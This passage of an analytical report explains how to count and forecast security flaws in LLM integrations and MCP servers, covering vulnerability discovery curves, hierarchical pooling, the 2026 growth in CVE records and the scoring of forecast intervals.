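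The dataset can't show how fast flaws are introduced either. It records fewer than two flaws a month on average, while Trend Micro's sweep suggests that at least 600 repositories were vulnerable. The two cover different periods and software, but the dataset clearly captures only a small part of the total. It also can't show a trend, because 20 of its 24 records give only the year of disclosure. Fourteen of those 20 appear under January 2025 because the team's software converted a year alone to 1 January.

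### Whether flaws per integration will rise or fall

A forecast for next year must also estimate how the number of flaws per integration will change. That number may rise, partly because integrations are gaining tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* reports that MCP servers grow more complex with new versions. Afsar found a median of 8 tools per working server, but 5% of servers had 46 or more. If each tool had a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be 4% for a server with 8 tools and 21% for one with 46.

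Wider permissions and more untrusted input could add to this. Of the services Censys found in April, 1,056 offered direct access to databases and 687 offered control of a computer system. Another 145 handled email or similar messages, and 172 collected content from websites, so strangers could supply text to the models that used them. These figures show that the conditions for serious flaws are common, but they don't show whether those conditions are becoming more common.

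AI-written code may be another cause. Trend Micro found signs of it in 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories it classified by hand, a share it considered disproportionate. But inexperienced people may both use AI tools more and review the results less, so this doesn't prove that the tools write worse code.

Safer defaults can reduce the number of flaws. The TypeScript version of MCP's software development kit (SDK), which many developers use to build servers and clients, once let a malicious web page reach an MCP server on the visitor's own computer. He et al. report that version 1.24.0 turned on protection against this, which helps every developer who updates. Support for OAuth login, however, is still optional. The protocol has included it since the March 2025 version, which 89.4% of the services in Censys's April data used, but Padilla found OAuth on few servers.

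Shared libraries can also nearly eliminate a type of mistake. Afsar checked the formal input descriptions of 2,766 tools and found no fatal errors, probably because developers generate most of these descriptions with the same few libraries. This finding concerns only correct formatting, so it is not evidence about security.

Better models could write safer code, find flaws before release and resist injected instructions. Resisting injected instructions would help less than it seems, because 18 of the 24 flaws in He and colleagues' data involved poor checking of input, and attackers could exploit the server-side ones without involving a model. Better code review by AI would address more of these flaws, but Trend Micro's researchers still had to discard about 23 false reports for every real one.

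It is unclear which effect is stronger, because nobody has measured flaws per integration repeatedly with the same method. For a one-year forecast, it would be reasonable to keep that number constant in the central case and also try half and double that number.

### One flaw in many products

Shared libraries prevent some mistakes, but a flaw in one reaches every product that uses the affected code. Hu and colleagues traced 180 known flaws through LLM-related packages. On average, a flaw reached 8.3 packages directly and 142.1 packages that depend on those. A few very popular packages pulled these averages above the medians, which were only 3 and 5. A critical flaw in Transformers, CVE-2023-6730, reached 1,336 packages in total.

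A package can include flawed code without ever running it, so these numbers are upper limits on how many packages an attacker could exploit. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, tested what happens when an agent does run such code. They built 52 cases around known flaws in open-source components, with inputs chosen to trigger them. The flaw took effect in 51 cases, and in 32 the effect appeared in the model's input. The experiment shows that a conventional flaw in a library can affect a model's input, but not how often this happens in normal use.

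Similar flaws don't always come from shared code. Akamai found vulnerabilities in three popular MCP servers for databases, all of which failed to check requests properly. The flaws were in separate projects and have separate CVE records, so they count as three flaws.

An analyst therefore needs separate counts of distinct flaws and of affected installations. "Flaws per new integration" should include only flaws in the integration's own code, with flaws in shared code added once:

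distinct flaws introduced = flaws in integrations' own code + flaws in shared code

Suppose developers release 5,000 new servers in a month, with an average of 0.05 flaws each in their own code, and all of them use an SDK whose latest version has two new flaws. The month adds 250 + 2 = 252 distinct flaws. If each server has one installation, there are 250 + 2 × 5,000 = 10,250 cases of a flaw on a running system. The count of distinct flaws is the one to use for the burden and for forecasting CVE records. The count of cases is the number of separate repairs operators must make, and the number of openings attackers have until those repairs are made.

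Scan data need the same treatment. In the April data, 6,043 services had a set of tools that no other service had, while 5,336 shared theirs with at least one other. If every shared set belonged to just two services, there would be 6,043 + 2,668 = 8,711 distinct sets among the 12,520 services. The real number is lower, because one group of 319 services had the same tools. Tool names are an imperfect guide to whether two servers run the same code, but an analyst who treats each of the 12,520 services as separate software will count many flaws more than once.

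## Fitting a discovery curve to reported flaws

A discovery curve is a formula for the total number of flaws reported in a product by a given time. An analyst fits the curve to past reports and extends it to predict future ones. Some curves have a ceiling, the total number of flaws that people will ever report. Subtracting the reports so far from the ceiling gives a rough estimate of the latent flaws, the largest unknown in the burden, but this estimate is nearly useless for a new LLM feature.

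### The main curves

Most discovery curves come from software reliability engineering, where they describe how testers find ordinary bugs. Ross Anderson, a security researcher, proposed an early one for vulnerabilities. Rescorla fitted further curves to public records in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Alhazmi and Malaiya compared the existing curves with one of their own in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*.

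In the table, t is the time since release. The other letters are constants that the analyst estimates, and their meaning changes from row to row.

| Curve | Flaws reported by time t | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | At + B | People report the same number every month |
| Anderson's thermodynamic | (k/γ) ln(Ct) | The monthly number falls in proportion to 1/t |
| Logarithmic | β₀ ln(1 + β₁t) | The monthly number keeps falling, but the total never stops growing |
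| Rescorla's quadratic | Bt²/2 + Kt | The monthly number changes by a fixed amount each month |
| Rescorla's exponential | N(1 − e^(−λt)) | There is a fixed pool of N flaws, and people find the same share of the remainder each month |
| Alhazmi and Malaiya's logistic | B / (BC e^(−ABt) + 1) | Attention to the product grows, and later the pool runs down |
| Alhazmi and Malaiya's effort-based | B(1 − e^(−λE)) | There is a fixed pool, and finds depend on total effort E, not on time |

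Anderson's curve assumes that finding a flaw removes it and that fixes add no new flaws. The constant γ accounts for users finding flaws more slowly than professional testers. In the exponential curve, a λ of 0.05 means people report about 5% of the remaining flaws each month.

According to Alhazmi and Malaiya, Anderson's, Rescorla's and the logarithmic curves all assume that people search equally hard throughout a product's life. The effort-based curve instead measures effort by the total time people spend using the product across all computers. Alhazmi and Malaiya say that it fitted very well but needs data that can be very hard to collect, so most studies use the logistic curve.

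### Deriving the logistic curve

Let y be the number of flaws reported so far. The logistic curve starts from this equation for the rate of new reports:

dy/dt = Ay(B − y)

B is the eventual total number of reports, so B − y is the number still to come, and reporting slows as that number shrinks. The factor y, the number of reports so far, is a stand-in for how many people are examining the product, which grows as the product becomes popular. A sets the overall speed of reporting.

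To solve the equation, put everything that contains y on one side:

dy / [y(B − y)] = A dt

The left-hand fraction equals (1/B) × [1/y + 1/(B − y)], so integrating both sides gives:

ln[y / (B − y)] = ABt + constant

Writing the constant as −ln(BC) and taking exponentials gives:

(B − y) / y = BC e^(−ABt)

y = B / (BC e^(−ABt) + 1)

C sets the starting point. At release, y = B/(BC + 1), so C = 1/y(0) − 1/B, and a larger C means fewer early reports and a later start to rapid growth. This is the same S-shaped curve that described the spread of MCP servers, with B as the ceiling and the product AB replacing r as the growth rate.

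As with the spread of servers, the rate peaks at the midpoint, when y = B/2 and BC e^(−ABt) = 1, so:

midpoint = ln(BC) / (AB)

peak rate = A × (B/2) × (B/2) = AB²/4

For Windows 95, Alhazmi and Malaiya estimated A = 0.002, B = 49.15 and C = 1.41. The curve therefore levels off at about 49 flaws. Its midpoint is about 43 months after release, when people were reporting roughly 1.2 flaws a month.

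### Fitting a curve step by step

The analyst first chooses a product and decides whether to fit its versions separately or together. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) fitted each browser release separately, because a Firefox version's code may differ from the previous version's by 30% or more. Combining versions gives more data, but the curve then describes a product that keeps changing.

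The next step is to decide how to count and date the flaws. Nguyen and Massacci describe a set of memory errors in Firefox 13 that appears as one entry in Mozilla's advisories but as three in its bug tracker and three in the US National Vulnerability Database. Either count can work if the analyst uses it throughout. Months are a sensible unit because daily and weekly counts fluctuate too much, but even monthly data contain artefacts. Rescorla found a peak in which many entries were dated 31 December 1999, probably because someone was clearing a year-end backlog.

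To estimate the constants, the analyst compares the number of reports in each month with the number that the curve predicts for it, which is y at the end of the month minus y at the start. If reports arrive independently, the best constants are those that maximise the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = sum over months of [reports × ln(predicted) − predicted] + a term that doesn't depend on the curve

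Many published studies fit the curve to cumulative totals. Each total includes the counts from all earlier months, so one unusual month shifts every later point. Adding up the counts also smooths the data, so almost any curve appears to fit well.

An extra constant always helps a curve to follow past data, so a fair comparison has to penalise it. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this:

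AIC = 2 × number of constants − 2 × log-likelihood

Alhazmi and Malaiya compared the curves using a version of AIC based on squared errors, where lower is better. The logistic curve did much better than the others for Windows 95, at 639 against 845 or more. For Windows XP, which was still new, the quadratic curve did better, at 249 against 273.

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast poorly, so the analyst should leave out the most recent months, fit the curve to the rest, and check its predictions against the months left out. The final forecast should include intervals for both the ceiling and the number of reports. One way to get the ceiling's interval is to try many ceilings, re-estimate the other constants for each, and keep every ceiling that fits almost as well as the best.

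### Why a year of reports cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose an LLM feature has been on the market for a year and AB is 0.2 a month. The table compares two logistic curves with very different ceilings.

| Month | Reports if B = 100 and BC = 50 | Reports if B = 1,000 and BC = 599 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 18 | 42 | 58 |
| 24 | 71 | 169 |
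| 36 | 96 | 691 |

The curves differ by less than one report throughout the first 12 months. Chance alone typically moves a count of 18 by about plus or minus four (the square root of 18), so no statistical test could distinguish them. Yet one curve has 82 reports still to come and the other has 982. An analyst therefore can't determine the ceiling, or how many latent flaws remain, from a year of data on a new LLM feature.

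By month 18 the curves differ by 16 reports, about twice the usual random variation, so an analyst could begin to tell them apart. In practice it would take longer, because the example assumes that the growth rate is known, whereas an analyst has to estimate it from the same few reports.

After 41 months, people had reported 88 flaws in Windows XP, and Alhazmi and Malaiya's logistic curve passed its fit test with a ceiling of about 108 total flaws. In *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software*, Singh, Bhatt and colleagues count 834 by 2017. Their count is broader, with 152 flaws by the end of 2004, but that explains only a small part of the gap between 108 and 834.

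Singh and colleagues' own ceilings for Windows XP also differ widely. A curve for XP alone gives 456, while a model in which discoveries in XP or its successor Vista lead to discoveries in the other gives 5,022. The combined model follows the XP data very closely, but some of its estimates are impossible. One constant, meant to be the proportion of Vista discoveries that people also found in XP, starts at 466%. The model also attributes about 66 XP flaws in 2012 to discoveries in Vista, although the data contain only 31 XP flaws for that year.

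Even a well-estimated ceiling would be lower than the number of flaws in the product, because reports also stop when people lose interest in old software and no longer look for flaws in it.

### How well the curves have predicted

Nguyen and Massacci ran the most thorough comparison of how well curves fit the data and how well they predict. They collected flaw reports up to July 2012 for 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. For each release, they took the data as it stood six months after launch, then seven months, and so on. This gave 4,063 samples, and they fitted eight curves to each.

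They scored a fit as 1 if it was good, 0 if it was poor and 0.5 if the test was inconclusive, and treated an average below 0.5 as failure. Anderson's curve and the quadratic failed. All the others were adequate in a release's first year. The exponential fell below the threshold after about month 15, and the linear and logarithmic curves near month 36. The logistic and two other S-shaped curves stayed adequate until about month 48, and no curve was adequate after that. Across all ages, the logistic curve scored 0.58.

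These scores are better for ranking the curves than for judging any one of them. Nguyen and Massacci applied a chi-squared test, which assumes independent counts, to cumulative totals, each of which includes the one before it. They also called a fit good if its p-value was at least 0.80, but a p-value isn't the probability that a curve is right.

To test prediction, they fitted a curve at one age and scored it on the months that followed. The next table lists the curves whose scores stayed above 0.5.

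| Age of the release | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | Linear, logistic, logarithmic | Linear | None clearly | None |
| 12 to 24 months | Linear, S-shaped | S-shaped from month 18 | Logistic from month 18 | None |
| 24 to 36 months | S-shaped | S-shaped | S-shaped | None |

For young releases, the straight line beat more elaborate curves because it has no ceiling on total flaws to get wrong. An LLM feature launched this year belongs in the top row, so a reasonable forecast would assume a constant number of reported flaws per month for the next three to six months. Beyond that, the analyst should run scenarios with several different ceilings and refit them every quarter.

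Movahedi, Cukier and Gashi (2019), in *Vulnerability Prediction Capability*, forecast further ahead. They fitted nine curves to flaws reported up to the end of 2015 for four families of operating systems and four browsers, then compared the predictions with the reports from 2016 to 2018. Two of the nine are the same logistic curve written differently. With that curve counted once, 46 fits passed the test on the earlier data, and 31 of them predicted too few flaws.

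The best-fitting curve often gave poor predictions. For Safari, the curve with the highest p-value (0.986) had an average error of 21%, while one with a p-value of 0.378 had an error of 3%. For Chrome, every curve that passed the fit test was 28% to 32% too low on average, while the quadratic, which failed the test, had an error of 8%.

These percentages understate the problem for a forecaster because they are based on cumulative totals, which include flaws already known when the forecast began. The best acceptable curve for Linux had an average error of 19%. An error of that size in the final total of 5,812 would be about 1,100 flaws, or 42% of the 2,628 reported during the three years.

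Movahedi and colleagues also trained a neural network, which had a smaller average error than the best acceptable curve for all eight products. They designed it to forecast one 30-day period at a time from recent counts. If it received each new count before making the next forecast, its task was easier than projecting a curve three years ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence that a neural network could make better long-range forecasts.

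### Adding effort to the curve

A curve might predict better if it included how hard people searched. To test this, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues searched OWASP Juice Shop, a web application deliberately built with flaws for training (*Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*). They found 43 flaws in eight sessions of about five hours. For each session, they recorded the time spent with each of two testing tools and on manual inspection. They used these three times as covariates, which are additional measurements that help predict the outcome.

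The logistic curve and eight versions of a curve with covariates were each fitted to the first seven sessions and used to predict the total number of flaws after the eighth. The logistic curve's prediction was off by about 2.4 flaws, or 1.3 when time was measured by actual use of the tools. The versions with covariates were off by between 0.3 and 3.0 flaws, so adding effort data did not always improve the prediction.

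Seven sessions are very few for estimating the five or six constants in the curves with covariates, and a single held-out session isn't enough to determine which version would predict best elsewhere. Researchers working on real products also rarely record their hours. Even if they did, a forecaster would have to predict next year's effort before using it to predict next year's reports.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

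The exponential and logistic curves assume that finding flaws leaves fewer to find. Rescorla looked for a resulting decline in quarterly reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, each with 39 to 111 reported flaws. Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant downward trend. The Windows NT data were too irregular to fit an exponential curve.

Rescorla then grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group had a clear decline in the rate of discovery. Rescorla concluded that this rate might be constant over long periods, in which case finding and fixing flaws would do little to reduce the number left for attackers.

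The analysis could have missed a real decline, especially with as few as 39 flaws. The dates were also approximate, because Rescorla's database didn't record when a flaw entered the code. The analysis used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. Rescorla argued that errors in those lists would mostly make flaws look younger than they were. That would exaggerate a decline, so it can't explain why the analysis found so little sign of one.

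Ozment and Schechter used better dates in *Milk or Wine*, tracing 140 flaws through the code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security high priority. Version 2.3, released in May 1998, already contained 87 of the flaws. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second half. The decline was statistically significant in a trend test by the end of the sixth year.

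Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models and found only a logarithmic one acceptable. In that model, the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, or roughly 10% a year. They also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. That estimate is weaker evidence than the decline, because a logarithmic curve never levels off and so doesn't define a total.

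The decline might also mean that fewer people were looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter point out that the discovery rate depends on effort, but they had no data on it. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes there could reflect fewer contributors as easily as fewer remaining flaws.

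Later work supports a slow decline. Ozment (2005) analysed a smaller set of OpenBSD data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. The larger study found that depletion began later and was slower than Ozment had predicted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

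The OpenBSD evidence is more convincing than Rescorla's because its dates are better, but it covers only a fixed body of old code in one unusually careful project. For a one-year forecast, a 10% decline is small compared with the other uncertainties, so an analyst could assume no depletion in the central case. However, the surge in AI-assisted searching in 2026 could deplete the flaws in old code much faster.

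### The quiet period after release

New software often has a quiet period before anyone reports a flaw in it. Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, called this the honeymoon effect. They found that the time from a release to its first reported flaw was usually longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. They argue that attackers and researchers need time to learn how a new product works, so the delay doesn't mean the code is better.

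The rising part of the logistic curve represents the same learning. Rescorla noticed that reports seemed to increase somewhat at first, perhaps because more people were using the software. But Alhazmi and Malaiya note that the learning phase may be barely noticeable if a product is well publicised and quickly adopted. That could apply to an assistant that a large vendor switches on for millions of users at once, particularly if researchers already know how to attack similar assistants.

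A few months without reports are therefore weak evidence about a feature's security. Both curves in the two-ceiling example predict about 1.5 new reports in the first three months. If reports arrive independently, the chance of seeing none is roughly one in four, even for the product that will eventually have 1,000 reports. An analyst who fits a curve to such a period may also get a growth rate that is far too low or far too high, depending on whether the data end just before or just after the first few reports.

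### How LLM features break the assumptions

Discovery curves with a ceiling assume a fixed pool of flaws, but developers keep changing LLM features and adding new flaws. Suppose people report 5% of latent flaws each month while developers add five new ones. The number of latent flaws settles at 100, and people keep reporting five a month for as long as development continues, so the cumulative total never levels off.

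Fitting each release separately would help, but releases share code. Kim (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery in Mutiple Version Software Systems*, studied this in the web server Apache and the database MySQL. A new version attracts attention, people find flaws in code it shares with the old version, and reports for the old version rise when the curve predicts a fall. Kim got a better fit by modelling the shared code. Doing the same for an LLM feature requires the code history, which outsiders have only for open-source products.

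A vendor can also replace the model behind a feature without releasing a new version of the product, so a flaw can appear or disappear while the product's own code stays the same. Alice's email assistant, for example, might ignore Bob's instructions with one model and follow them with the next. Analysts should record the model changes that vendors announce and treat a major change as a new release. Many changes to hosted models are invisible from outside, and the curve can't account for those.

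Flaw reports also arrive in clusters, because once a researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions in a web page, others can try it on dozens of assistants in the same week. This violates Rescorla's assumption that any remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. If 18 reports come from 18 separate discoveries, the count typically varies by about four by chance. If they come from six discoveries that each affect three products, it varies by about seven, so an interval that ignores the clusters will be much too narrow.

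Ozment and Schechter dealt with clusters by counting closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one flaw. An analyst can do the same to estimate how often new techniques appear, and still use the full count to estimate the burden.

The most basic difficulty is that there are few reports. Ma and colleagues' data average only 0.18 LLM-in-the-loop flaws per component over three years, so most LLM products have no data to fit a curve to. Ozment and Schechter had 87 old flaws in a single product, but when they divided the study into eight periods, the uncertainty was so large that an exponential curve, an S-shaped curve or a straight line could have fitted.

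### Pooling products in a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates a separate discovery rate for each product but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the products' data. Estimates for products with few reports are therefore close to the group average, while estimates for products with long records depend mostly on their own data.

In a simple version, each product has a constant monthly rate, and the rates across the group follow a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers. The estimate for one product is:

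estimated monthly rate = (a + reports) / (b + months observed)

The group average is a/b, and b determines how strongly the group influences each product. With invented values of a = 2 and b = 8, the group average is 0.25 reports a month:

| Product | Months observed | Reports | Rate from its own data | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, no reports | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| New, many reports | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
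| Older, many reports | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The product with no reports no longer has an estimated rate of zero, which would be an absurd forecast after six months. The two busy products have the same rate in their own data, but the older one's estimate stays closer to that rate because its record is four times as long.

Pooling can also supply part of a curve's shape. If older assistants had similar growth rates, forecasters can use that rate for a new one until it has enough reports of its own. Alhazmi and Malaiya report that limiting a curve's constants to values seen in earlier products significantly improved its predictions. They also suggest initially estimating the ceiling from the size of the software and the usual number of flaws per line of code in similar software. This estimate is doubtful for LLM features, because a flaw may depend more on which data and tools the model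 can reach than on how much code surrounds it.

Pooling products, even 50 of them, won't reveal a ceiling if every LLM feature in the group is still on the rising part of its curve. An analyst could use ceilings from browsers or operating systems, but the forecast would then depend on LLM features aging in the same way.

The products must also be similar enough to share a distribution. An email assistant and an MCP server for a database may have little in common, and pooling them would pull both estimates towards an average that fits neither product. The analyst can put them in separate groups, but each group will then have fewer reports.

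Clusters are also a problem, because 50 products that are all open to one injection technique provide much less evidence than 50 independent products. The model can include a monthly effect common to all products, which stops one published technique from looking like 50 separate trends and widens the intervals appropriately. It still can't predict when somebody will publish the next technique. It also can't distinguish a rise in reports across the whole group caused by worse software from one caused by more people searching.

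## Correcting for changes in search effort and reporting

When reports of flaws rise, developers may be adding more flaws, people may be searching harder, or issuers may be recording more of what people find. The number of CVE records published in a month is roughly:

records = latent flaws × share found × share recorded

The share recorded is the fraction of found flaws that get a CVE record. Suppose software contains 10,000 latent flaws, people find 2% of them in a month, and 60% of those get a record, which gives 120 records. If people later find 3% a month and 80% of those get a record, the monthly count doubles to 240, although the software is no worse.

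The formula leaves out timing. Issuers sometimes publish records for flaws that people found long ago. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) describes a GitHub campaign to assign CVE numbers to advisories that the company had already published without them. Changes in disclosure habits also affect when records appear. Researchers used to give vendors about 90 days to fix a flaw before going public, but *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that some now publish immediately, arguing that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can. If everyone dropped a three-month delay, there would be a one-time increase of about three months' worth of records, and the monthly count would then return to its old level.

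The share of flaws that are recorded can also fall. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) discusses small applications that AI systems write on demand, most of whose flaws will never get a CVE record.

### What rose in 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft supplied two thirds of the increase over 2025. All other issuers together added about 16,700 records. Since they had published fewer than 39,638 in the 2025 period, their output grew by more than 42%.

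An analyst should take all the figures in a comparison from one source, because counts differ between sources. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Their January count was 17% higher than Lbath and colleagues' count.

Much of the evidence suggests that people are searching harder for flaws. They reported old severe bugs 6 to 11 times as often, even though those bugs were already in the software in 2025. Most of that rise followed the overall growth in records, but the share of old bugs among the records that Lbath and colleagues could date also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The number of people and organisations credited with finding flaws rose from 3,987 to 10,326. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025.

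AI's share of the increase is much harder to estimate. Records naming an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. They make up only 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's records, and their growth accounts for about 4% of the total increase. But most records name no tool, so the public records are compatible with AI accounting for anything from 4% to nearly all of the increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI search drives "a majority of what we're seeing" (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 records up to 9 November, so if Bressers is right, most of the AI-assisted finds came from people outside Anthropic using AI tools.

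### Holding the issuers fixed

Part of the growth in CVE records comes from new issuers. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, the CVE Program has widened the range of organisations that may assign CVE numbers. An analyst can remove this effect by counting only records from issuers that were active in both periods being compared.

That isn't enough when an existing issuer changes what it records. GitHub and VulnCheck were issuers in both 2025 and 2026 but expanded their work, so the next step is to examine each large issuer separately. The table uses Gamblin's figures for January to April.

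| Issuer | 2025 | 2026 | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | Numbering of existing advisories |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | Numbering of flaws no other issuer had claimed |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | More reports from the community |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | Steady growth |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | More frequent disclosure |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | Partly AI search of its code |
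| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | Fewer disclosures for WordPress plugins |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | Other issuers took over products |

The combined total for all eight issuers grew by 45%, but without GitHub and VulnCheck it fell by 8%. The total for the Linux kernel, Chrome and Mozilla, which cover mainly their own code, grew by 56%. This last figure is the most useful for measuring whether people are finding more flaws in the same software, because those issuers' responsibilities stayed much the same. However, it covers only three projects, and Chrome's faster disclosure could be partly a change in reporting.

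Wider cataloguing doesn't explain the growth in records after May. Gamblin concluded that month that it explained most of the growth so far, which was reasonable given four months of data, and expected GitHub's part to level off once the company had numbered its old advisories. Over ten months, Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as in the same months of 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, that number had never grown by a factor of more than 1.3 in a year. Records from third-party issuers grew by a factor of only 1.6. GitHub's old advisories also can't account for the growth in Microsoft's monthly update, which had about 100 advisories before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to counts by Cisco's research unit Talos that Hinton reports.

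Even a single vendor's vulnerability count can change because of policy. In 2024, for example, Microsoft and Google began assigning CVE numbers to some flaws in their hosted services. An analyst should read each large issuer's announcements before attributing growth in its count to the discovery of more flaws.

Fixing the issuers also helps with proportions. The share of records with a critical or high severity rating rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, which could have happened just because issuers that report serious flaws became more active. To check, the analyst gives each issuer the weight it had in 2025:

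adjusted share = sum over issuers of (issuer's part of 2025 records × its severe share in 2026)

For the severity share, Lbath and colleagues got 57% when they held the 2025 issuers fixed, so a different mix of issuers doesn't explain the rise. They didn't adjust the number of records in this way.

### A forecast with two baselines

FIRST (2026), an international association of incident response teams, published its annual forecast of CVE records on 11 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. In June the association raised its forecast to about 66,000. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the number of records passed the revised forecast in September. By VulnCheck's count, it passed 100,000 on 13 November,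 though Cornelißen notes that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning.

Gamblin, who works on these forecasts, wrote in May that records were running 46.3% above the February forecast. The baseline for that percentage is 43,757, the sum of twelve monthly predictions. Gamblin also attributes these predictions to FIRST but doesn't explain how they relate to the published median. They imply fewer records in 2026 than the 49,972 in 2025.

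The choice of baseline changes the result considerably. The monthly predictions for January to April add up to 13,873, and the actual number was 20,293, which is 46.3% higher. If the analyst scales the same monthly pattern up to a yearly total of 59,427, the expected number for those months becomes about 18,840, and the actual number is only 8% higher. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, gives the 46.3% alongside the median of 59,427. A reader who applied that percentage to the median would get a yearly total of about 87,000, which neither forecast supports.

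The median of 59,427 is the better one to evaluate, because it has an interval.

### Whether 2026 will end inside the interval

By the end of October there were 89,749 records, so November and December could add at most 27,924 without pushing the year's total past the upper limit. That is an average of 13,962 a month, 18% below October's number. If both months match October, the year will end at about 123,600.

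Early November showed no slowdown. If CVE.ICU counts records roughly as Lbath and colleagues do, issuers published about 7,900 in the first 13 days, or 609 a day, compared with 547 a day in October. The holidays could reduce December's count, although Gamblin's monthly forecasts don't show a dip. The year will probably finish slightly above the interval. A probability of about 80% seems reasonable, though this is a judgement rather than a model's output.

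The interval's limits are the median divided by 1.98 and the median multiplied by 1.98, which fits a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(1.98) / 1.645 = 0.415. That distribution gives a chance of about 10% that the total would be more than 100,000 records and about 34% that it would be fewer than 50,000. Yet Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) describes 2026 as almost certain to exceed the previous year's total. If that is right, the distribution gave far too much weight to low totals.

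In the same article, Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, puts the chance of exceeding 118,000 at 10%. A 90% interval with equal tails leaves only 5% above its upper limit, so the 10% may be the total for both tails.

### Coverage and scoring

If a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about 10% of outcomes still fall outside them, so one miss is weak evidence of overconfidence. The 2025 total also passed the upper end of that year's range, but only on the last day of the year, and the yearly forecast was off by only 7.48%. If both ranges were 90% intervals and the years were independent, the probability of two misses in a row would be 1%. Because the years aren't fully independent and the 2025 miss was tiny, the 1% figure overstates the evidence for overconfidence.

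Yearly totals accumulate too slowly to test calibration. Even with 20 independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get from 16 to 20 outcomes inside the intervals about 96% of the time. Monthly forecasts for separate issuers provide more cases, but a shock that affects many issuers, such as a new AI model, can make many forecasts fail together.

Coverage alone also rewards useless forecasts, since an interval from zero to a billion always succeeds. A proper scoring rule avoids this by giving forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. For a 90% interval from L to U and an outcome x, the interval score is:

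score = (U − L) + 20 × (distance of x outside the interval)

The score is the width of the interval from L to U, plus a penalty of 20 times the distance from the outcome x to the interval. The distance is zero if x is inside, and a lower score is better. The 20 is 2 divided by 0.10, the probability outside the interval. Raising U by one record always adds 1 to the width, and reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome is higher than U. The added width equals the expected reduction in the penalty when the chance of a higher outcome is 1 in 20, or 5%. A forecaster therefore does best by setting U at the point they think the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding, and L at the point they think it has a 5% chance of falling below.

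The table compares the February interval with two invented ones:

| Interval | Score if the year ends at 66,000 | Score if it ends at 123,600 |
|---|---|---|
| February forecast: 30,012 to 117,673 | 87,661 | 206,201 |
| Narrow: 60,000 to 72,000 | 12,000 | 1,044,000 |
| Very wide: 5,000 to 500,000 | 495,000 | 495,000 |

The narrow interval would have scored best in a quiet year but would score very badly in 2026. The February interval scores better than the very wide one in both cases, even though it misses the higher outcome. When comparing forecasts across several years, an analyst should score the logarithms of the totals so that years with large totals don't dominate the comparison.

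Gamblin divides each error by the actual number and reports an average error of 30.6% for the monthly predictions from January to April. Dividing by the predicted number gives 45.7%. Dividing by the actual number favours low forecasts, because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount.

### Backtesting

A backtest makes forecasts from several past dates, using only the data available on each date, and compares them with what happened next. It should include a simple benchmark, because a more complex model is only worth using if it forecasts better than the benchmark.

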